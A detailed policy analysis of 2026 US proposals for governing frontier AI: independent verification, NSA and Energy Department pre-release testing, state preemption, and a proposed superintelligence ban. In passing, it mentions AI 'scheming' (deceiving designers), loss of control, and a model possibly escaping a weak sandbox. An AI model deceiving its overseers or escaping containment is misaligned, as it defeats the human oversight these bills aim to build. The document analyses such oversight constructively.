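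ARI proposes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government assess developers itself at first, because no independent private market for assessments exists yet. Approved private assessors could gradually take over. Khan also argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent when so few companies need to be examined. Public assessors would not depend on developers for income, but the government would have to compete with them for a small number of experts, and an administration could pressure its own assessors.

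The objection seems largely right, given the July text's payment arrangements. An IVO could still be independent if the Under Secretary wrote and enforced strict rules, but the bill does not guarantee either.

### Is there a measurable standard?

A compliance auditor at least has the company's own framework to check against. The SaferAI study found that many existing frameworks are too vague to check against, but the Under Secretary's minimum requirements could make them more precise.

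The IVO's question is much harder. One natural reading of the definition is that a model passes if:

anticipated benefits > probability of a catastrophe × harm from the catastrophe

A model with anticipated benefits of $50 billion over a year and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected harm is $10 billion. At a 6% chance, the expected harm would be $60 billion and the model would fail. No one has enough experience with such disasters to distinguish reliably between 1% and 6%, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions.

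The estimate of benefits matters just as much. If the expected benefits rose to $200 billion, the model would pass even with a 6% chance of disaster, although it would be no safer. The bill does not define which benefits count or how to compare them with deaths. Developers would have an incentive to be optimistic about future medicines and economic growth.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees flexibility as one of the bill's strengths. He argues that licensing assessors is better than writing detailed technical standards into law, because models and the best safety practices keep changing. A test that Congress chose in 2026 might be useless by 2028. Fathom makes a similar point and wants competing organizations to improve their methods over time.

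This is a good argument against putting one test in a statute, but it assumes that assessors will have some good methods. Khan points out that the necessary evaluation methods do not yet exist. Competition between IVOs could also work badly, since each IVO would propose its own measurements and a developer could choose the IVO whose approach suited it best.

Under the bill, an IVO would therefore have to answer a question without a reliable way to measure the answer. The Under Secretary could narrow the differences between IVOs by setting minimum requirements for assessments and rejecting weak plans. The system's strictness would depend heavily on those decisions and on who served as Under Secretary.

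### Trahan's November revisions

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a revised bill. The bill would have the government assign evaluators, guarantee them access to developers, allow corrective orders and create an Office of AI Security. Many details could change, because the full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

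Having the government assign evaluators is the most important change for their independence. If developers could not choose their evaluators, evaluators would have less reason to be lenient to win or keep clients. Assignment does not determine who pays, though, and an evaluator could still feel pressure if a developer could delay payment or dispute the bill.

Guaranteed access would strengthen the weaker right of access already in the July text. It would be useful to specify how quickly a developer must respond and who decides whether a request is reasonable. An evaluator that waits three weeks to test a model may learn about a danger after the model's release.

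Corrective orders would let the government compel a company to act before a catastrophe is imminent, when it could otherwise issue only recommendations that the company can ignore, not an emergency order. In the virus example, the government could require better safeguards without showing that an attack was close. Fathom had asked for this kind of earlier intervention when the sponsors introduced the bill in July.

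The new office could give the government its own experts to supervise evaluators and question their conclusions. It might also help develop better tests, but creating the office would not be enough to solve the measurement problem. That would also take money, experienced staff and probably several years.

The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. It would let states keep stricter laws. Trahan proposed these changes, but Obernolte had not agreed to them, and they were not part of H.R. 9925 as introduced.

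### The SAFE AI Act outline

The same day, Democratic Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office. It would also provide civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

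The name is easy to confuse with other proposals. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has a separate AI safety bill, which PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* calls the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Warner wants to require safety testing before release, according to Belmore's *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (2026). Another Senate bill, the SAFE ("Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation") AI Act, would ban federal agencies from using certain AI models, according to AIP's page on the bill (2026).

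The House outline has a lot in common with the FRONTIER Act. Maloy said the outline would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work, and Jacobs described it as a minimum that states could exceed, which is also Trahan's new position. Anthropic has also drafted a bill with similar features. Under that bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review developers regularly and report imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

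This agreement makes some form of outside assessment more likely to survive in a later bill. It is much weaker evidence of how strict the assessment would be, which depends on who chooses and pays the assessors and what happens when a developer rejects their advice. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors had not published bill text when they released the outline, and Beyer said they were still seeking advice from experts and safety leaders.

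## Which US bills would have the government review models before release?

The FRONTIER Act would leave most testing to private assessors, but two other bipartisan bills would require federal testing. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) test new models. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would assign the testing to the Energy Department. Both bills were in committee in early December 2026, so developers could still choose whether to let the government examine a model before release.

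### The voluntary system

President Trump set up the current system on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a way for developers to offer their models for review. The NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. A public release might come later.

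The 30 days look like a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The qualifying tests measure only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking might never be covered. The order also rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

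The government soon took much stronger action, using new export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public on 12 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis for the action against Anthropic. In August, five Democratic senators called the administration's oversight unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The June order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so even a developer that cooperated fully would have no guarantee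 against a similar intervention.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord. Each company promised to have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. The controls should apply during both training and deployment and keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways, according to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

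The accord does not provide for government testing. It also has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities*, 2026). A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

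### The American AI Security Act

Rep. Josh Gottheimer complained on the day of the June order that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He and Lawler announced a bill on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes how the review would work.

The Commerce Department would first write regulations for the covered models, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Before releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to complete its review,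 with one possible 30-day extension.

The developer would then generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act developers could mostly reject an assessor's recommendations. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would give the NSA something close to a veto, because it could recommend a safeguard that is very expensive or that nobody yet knows how to build.

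The bill also lets a developer deploy its model if the government misses the review deadline. Suppose a company gives the NSA a model on 1 March. The NSA has until 31 March to review it, or 30 April if it uses the extension. If it recommends stronger safeguards on 30 April and the company needs three weeks to build them, the release moves to 21 May. If the NSA has not finished by 30 April, the company can release the model unchanged the next day.

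The result could therefore depend on how busy the NSA is. If several companies submitted models in the same month, a dangerous one might get through because nobody had finished testing it. The deadline could also give an evaluator with worrying but incomplete results a reason to issue broad recommendations on the last day, since the bill would otherwise let the model go ahead.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

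Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up its testing program. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and training details. A developer that refused could not deploy its system, even as a free open-source release, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

The U.S. Senate text does not require approval before release, though Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the process as "pre-market approvals". The department would test a system and give the developer a formal report on its risks. The bill sets no score that the system must reach and gives the department no power to forbid a release because of bad results, so a developer that had taken part could learn that its model helps people build weapons and still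 release it.

The bill also does not set a deadline for testing or make clear whether a developer must wait for the results. A company could argue that it had participated as soon as it handed over the model, but that reading would make the review almost pointless. The department could reply that participation lasts until the tests end, which would let it hold up a release indefinitely by testing slowly. Congress would need to choose a rule to prevent either outcome.

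The tests would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", a much broader category than the NSA's list of dangers. It includes loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", meaning that a system deceives the people who design or run it. It also includes significant damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets. A laboratory test could measure little of a system's effect on jobs, which depends on how many employers adopt it after release. The definition of loss of control is also very loose. It covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that answered in English when told to use French would technically qualify.

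The bill makes more sense as preparation for a later law. Its stated purpose is to give Congress test data. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would also have to propose automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and any new agency or funding the system would need. If superintelligence seemed likely, the program would develop options for preventing or managing it, potentially including nationalization.

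The department would update its recommendations every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the program took its full 90 days to start, the department would have only about nine months before its first deadline to test systems and use the results to design a permanent regime.

Daniel Ho of Stanford University supports testing before deployment but argues it "is not enough", according to Biometric Update. He also wants developers to report problems that appear after deployment. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not require such reports, but the FRONTIER Act and the state laws do, so Congress could combine testing with reporting.

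### The Senate's duty-of-care draft

In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block a model's release. They were Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the terms, which Reuters had learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks.

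The draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. They would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could ask for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

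A duty of care spares Congress from having to choose the right tests in advance. As methods improved, a developer that ignored them would find it harder to call its precautions reasonable. But someone still has to decide what is reasonable, and current industry practice is a poor guide, given how low companies' safety frameworks scored in the SaferAI study. The senators also had not settled who would run the safety tests or how much power the government should have. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

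The draft seems to have stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it the following week. It was still awaiting introduction on 16 September, according to *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026). On 7 October, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat released her own framework for catastrophic risks (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026). By then Congress was out of session until after the midterm elections.

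In mid-October, The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had drafted a bill. They do not appear to have introduced it or published its text by early December. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) does not include the draft among the leading proposals and found no clear consensus on what could pass. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, so Thune and Cruz will lose the positions that let them bring a bill forward.

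Senator Mark Warner was also pushing for pre-release testing before the elections, and has had no more success. His Secure AI Development Act would create a testing framework for frontier models and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) reports that a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Warner in the Senate around the start of October.

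### Who would test, and what if they don't finish?

| Text | Who tests | Main dangers | If testing is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | NSA and other federal agencies | Hacking | Developer may release |
| September 2026 accord | Company teams and external auditors | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking | No rule |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Developer may release after the deadline |
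| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Loss of control, scheming, weaponization, infrastructure, civil liberties, competition and jobs | No deadline, and unclear whether the developer must wait |
| Senate draft | Undecided in September | Catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear threats | Unknown |

The last column matters most when the government is short of staff. If a developer can release a model once time runs out, the public bears the risk of an unfinished review. Making the developer wait would instead delay the company's release, and an administration could punish a company it disliked by not finishing the review. The Sanders-Casar bill would put more of the burden on developers by requiring federal approval for advanced systems.

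King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* describes a bill, probably Warner's, with a 21-day period for NSA testing. The bill does not make release depend on the tests or specify what happens if the NSA needs more time.

The American AI Security Act's rule is a reasonable compromise if the NSA has enough staff to meet most of its deadlines. A better version might let the government ask a court for more time when early results suggest a serious danger. That would protect the public in the worst cases without letting an agency delay every release.

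### Delay and government capacity

Trump's main objection to regulation is economic. In September he wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", WLRN reports. But the American AI Security Act would probably add only a modest delay for a company that already cooperates. The June order already provides for up to 30 days of government access, so most of the extra time would come from the possible extension and from carrying out recommendations. A company that currently refuses any review would face a longer delay, but it may also be the one the government most needs to examine.

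The number of reviews could cause more trouble than their length, because every substantial modification would start a new one. If the Commerce Department defined "substantial" broadly, a company that updated its models every couple of months could have one under review almost all year. Delaying a model that finds software flaws can also reduce safety by keeping it from the people who fix them. The June order partly addresses this by letting trusted partners, including some that protect critical infrastructure, use a model early.

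A shortage of qualified government staff is a more serious objection. Congress has not formally authorized the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the center for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen as saying that without federal workers to enforce the draft, "it's just words on paper". Compulsory reviews would need even more staff, because the government would have to test every covered model.

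According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside organizations cannot replace government reviewers because they lack the capacity and security clearances. He has a good point about clearances, since a tester may need secret information to judge whether a model's advice on building a weapon would work. But the government may lack capacity too. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking but would probably need help with biological weapons. The Energy Department has some of the world's most capable supercomputers and long experience in national security research, but would have to cover a far wider range of dangers.

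The government could save staff by writing the tests and letting developers run them. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, proposed this approach in 2024, FedScoop reports. A new Commerce Department office would issue a "take-home test" for extreme risks. But a company could run the test carelessly or report only its best results, so the government would still need experts to check.

These problems are a good reason to fund the reviewers first and keep their list of dangers short, but a weaker reason to keep access voluntary. The June export controls suggest that a sufficiently alarmed government will intervene anyway, and with fixed deadlines in law, companies would at least know what to expect. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei responded to the June order by proposing compulsory third-party testing, according to Lau and colleagues.

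### Models that companies use only internally

A review before release can come too late, because a model can cause harm while its developer is testing it or using it internally. The Hugging Face breach in July happened during OpenAI's tests. One of the two models involved was unreleased, so a release review might not have started. The other was from the GPT-5.6 family. The government had asked OpenAI in June to limit that family to vetted partners, but limiting who could use the models did not secure OpenAI's test environment.

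The American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, would have the same weakness. The NSA would examine a model for dangerous abilities when the developer planned to release or deploy it, but would not test separately for loss of control. If the NSA found that a model was good at hacking, this might lead to better safeguards for customers, but by then the model could already have escaped from a badly designed sandbox.

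The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's duty to participate would cover any developer that has taken steps to start a training run above the bill's compute threshold, so the Energy Department could demand the weights of an unreleased model and test it. The department could not order the company to stop using the model internally, because the bill's ban on deployment applies only when a developer gives someone outside the company access.

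Outside evaluators with continuing access would catch more of these problems. In September, Amodei proposed that developers give them "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic planned to offer evaluators desks, badges and laptops, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman quickly made a similar commitment, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Companies can withdraw these voluntary offers, but the FRONTIER Act would make continuing assessment compulsory for the very largest developers.

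Release reviews would remain especially useful for open-source models, because a company that publishes a model's weights cannot take back the copies others have downloaded. Anthropic could withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June because it controlled access to them.

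## Would a federal law replace state laws, and can one pass?

Congress could override the state frontier laws or build on them. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. A federal ceiling bars stricter state rules. Congress imposed one in 1978, when it stopped states from regulating airline fares.

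The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones, while Trahan's November revision would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. The choice between them could determine whether California can close the gaps that the Hugging Face incident exposed or has to wait for Congress.

### One audit rule under four federal texts

Suppose a state passes a law in 2027 that requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to have an outside auditor check its safety practices once a year.

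The June 2026 discussion draft would have blocked most of that law for three years. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but let states regulate what happens at or after deployment. The auditor could not have checked how a company trained and tested a model, but might have been able to check how it monitored one already on sale. The state could have enforced the whole law after three years, unless Congress renewed the ban.

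The Washington Examiner reported, probably mistakenly, that the June draft would not override Illinois's S.B. 315. DLA Piper concluded that the draft could preempt all three state frontier laws, and Trahan's office said it would federalize them, Saxena reports.

H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. The bill text on Trahan's website would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The hypothetical audit is clearly an outside audit, so the state could not enforce it. The bill's own annual audit applies only to large developers, so a small laboratory with a frontier model would face neither audit.

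The meaning of "new" is unclear. If it refers only to obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, S.B. 53 would remain in force. But the bill may also override existing laws, because it forbids states to "enforce" such obligations, and the July summary from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Under either reading, California could not later adopt the reporting and testing rules that its expert panel recommended in November.

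If the bill overrides existing state laws, states could lose their rules before the federal ones begin. For example, if it became law on 1 July 2027, California could no longer enforce its requirement to publish a framework from that day, but developers would have until 1 July 2028 to publish one under the federal act. One supporter of the bill, quoted in a congressional statement archived on Capitol Releases, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

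Under H.R. 9925, states could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue. They could also protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. The three areas the bill blocks do not include whistleblower protection or, read literally, a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. A state might therefore be free to revive that requirement, which was the most disputed part of S.B. 1047, but not to require a yearly audit.

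Trahan's November version would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal act and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The hypothetical audit would probably survive, because it covers companies that the federal audit leaves out. A law that is stricter in one way and laxer in another would be harder to judge. S.B. 53, for example, has whistleblower protections that H.R. 9925 lacks, but a longer deadline for reporting most incidents. A court would need to know whether to compare whole laws or individual provisions. The bill's text might settle this, but Trahan had not published it.

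According to Stan, the Senate's duty-of-care draft would override state AI laws, so it appears to bar states from setting stricter rules. Some Republicans have accepted federal minimums that states can exceed. For example, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would preempt certain state rules but expressly allow states to provide greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

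| Federal text | Ceiling or floor | State rules displaced | Duration | Would the yearly audit survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 draft | Ceiling | Rules on developing models | Three years, renewable | Mostly not |
| H.R. 9925 | Ceiling | Catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits, incident reporting | No end date | No |
| Trahan's November summary | Floor | Rules weaker than the federal ones | Text unpublished | Probably |
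| Senate draft | Apparently a ceiling | State AI laws, exact scope unknown | Unknown | Probably not |

### What the December 2025 order can do without Congress

President Trump has tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress to pass a law. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, Broadband Breakfast reports. It required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to recommend preemption legislation to Congress, according to *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026).

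The order cannot cancel a state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, but a president's policy preference does not. To defeat S.B. 53, the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law already violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. It could argue, for example, that California is forcing companies to speak or is burdening commerce between states. The argument that S.B. 53 conflicts with a federal statute is weak while Congress has no frontier law. The funding threat is also limited because Congress sets the terms of federal grants, so a state that lost money could sue, arguing that Congress never authorized the condition.

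The order did not stop states from passing AI laws. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois enacted S.B. 315 the following July. The administration had more success with direct pressure in Utah, where Republicans control the legislature. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had proposed a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large developers. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

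### One national standard or many state laws?

Supporters of a ceiling want companies to follow one set of rules. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, warned of falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

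About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025. Only California had a frontier law at the time. Preempting frontier laws alone would presumably save much less, since they cover few companies and are largely copied from one another. For example, OpenAI wrote a single framework for California, New York and Illinois.

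At a panel on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a better example of conflicting rules. Some state laws require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also argued that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. But H.R. 9925 would not resolve the age-verification conflict, because it would leave child safety to the states.

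There is still a reasonable case for national rules on catastrophic risk. A pandemic or a cyberattack would not stop at a state border, and a large state's rules can affect how a company develops models for the whole country. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, told the same panel that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Conflicts between state laws could also get worse if ten states each required their own approved auditor. A federal floor could reduce these conflicts by making states accept the federal audit where it covers the same requirements.

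Opponents of a ceiling mainly object to replacing working state laws with federal ones that may be weak or late. MeriTalk reports that Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called state lawmakers a "backstop" during two decades in which Congress stalled on technology. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They predicted that technology companies would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court, even though its sponsors meant to preserve many of them.

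The speed of AI development strengthens this objection. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the June draft's freeze. H.R. 9925's bar would last until Congress repealed it. California produced recommendations for a stricter law less than four months after the Hugging Face breach. Under a federal ceiling, the state would have to persuade both chambers of Congress and the president to make the same changes.

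Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, backed the FRONTIER Act once its preemption covered only catastrophic-risk issues, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who also spoke on the December panel, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. That would give industry some consistency and still let states respond to new dangers. A federal floor that states can exceed seems better than a ceiling while the federal system is untested, because a mistake in a ceiling would bind every state.

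### The record so far

House committees have approved AI bills, but House leaders have been slow to schedule votes. Eleven bills drawn from the June draft cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena. The FRONTIER Act was not among them. Obernolte hoped it would get a hearing in November and that a combined package would be ready for a floor vote in December. By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill without his agreement.

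The Senate has moved no faster. Stan reports that Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. By 29 September the bipartisan safety talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

A frontier law is therefore very unlikely before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in those last weeks, but it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Limits on AI chip exports have a better chance, because lawmakers were trying to attach them to the annual defense bill, which Congress usually passes. Crowell & Moring also name chip exports as the AI issue Congress might act on before January.

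### What the midterm elections change

Democrats take control of both chambers in January and will decide which bills get hearings and votes. They will also have some evidence of public support. Crowell & Moring reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

A federal law that bars states from setting stricter AI rules now looks unlikely to pass the House. Lieu, who becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, would reject such a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. He is drafting his own testing, auditing and disclosure bill, which would set minimum standards that states could exceed. Some Republicans also dislike preemption. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter" in June, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

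A federal floor could pass the House with Democratic votes alone, but not the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. Unless Democrats changed the rules, all 56 of their senators would need four Republicans to join them. President Trump would then have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto. If every member voted, an override would require 31 Republicans to join the 259 Democrats in the House, and 11 to join the Democrats in the Senate.

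Trump's signature may be the hardest approval to get. The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and in its March 2026 framework it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A strong federal law that set only minimum requirements, which states could exceed, would give the president new regulation without the uniform rules he wants. One possible compromise is to bar states from exceeding federal rules on details such as reporting forms and deadlines, but let them go further on audits and safeguards. The Associated Press reports that, as of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should preempt state ones at all.

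The state elections may make that bargain harder. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. More states could now pass frontier laws. That would give companies a stronger reason to accept federal regulation in exchange for preemption, but it would also give Democrats more to lose by agreeing to a ceiling.

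A law on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports has the best prospects. At the September event that Saxena covered, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said disclosure and audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. In November, Cruz hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

First, Democrats have to decide who will write the bill. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a new select committee on AI, WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports. Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", and Senator Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance Committee chair, wanted to see the details first. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their own authority. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats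 reelected as their leader on 1 December, had not taken a position. A new committee would need time to hire staff, and unless it could send bills directly to the floor, the existing committees would still have to approve its proposals.

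## What would the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act prohibit?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would limit how powerful an AI model could become, while the disclosure and audit rules with the best prospects in Congress would let companies keep building more powerful models. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, released the Act's text on 23 September 2026.

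The bill's four main parts apply to different systems. The pause could cover a model just because its training run was large, even if the model were far from superintelligent.

| Part of the bill | Systems covered | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | AI that exceeds people in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Nobody may develop, deploy, acquire or distribute it | Permanent |
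| Precursor restrictions | AI with certain dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people | Companies may not build it, or must remove the ability | Apparently permanent |
| Pause | AI trained with 10^25 operations or more | Development stops | Until a new department has staff and rules |
| Charters and approvals | The same advanced AI | Companies need federal permission to build and release it | From the end of the pause |

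### How the definition changed

According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The ban has no revenue threshold, so it would apply to a university or a hobbyist as well as to OpenAI. It also covers acquiring a superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), so an American company could not buy one from a foreign laboratory.

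The performance test is narrower than the one in Sanders and Casar's 3 September version, which an AI could meet by matching people across a broad range of domains. Suppose an AI outperforms human experts in four fields out of ten, equals them in three and does worse in three. It at least matches them in seven, which is probably a broad range, so the earlier definition would cover it. The later definition would not, because the AI outperforms them in only four.

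The earlier summary also covered any system that someone could easily modify to reach the required level. The sponsors' later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, leaves this out. The omission could matter a lot, because developers often improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to reason. If only the model's performance when tested counts, a company could stop just below the required level and let its customers make the changes needed to reach it.

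The example above compares the AI with experts, but the definition refers only to human performance. A comparison with the average adult would give a very different result, since most adults know little law, medicine or programming. Someone also has to decide what counts as a domain. If algebra, geometry and number theory count separately in a list of ten domains, an AI that beats people at mathematics has three of the six it needs for a majority. The new department could settle these questions by regulation. Otherwise, a jury might have to settle them in a criminal trial, because violations could bring prison terms as well as the dissolution of a company.

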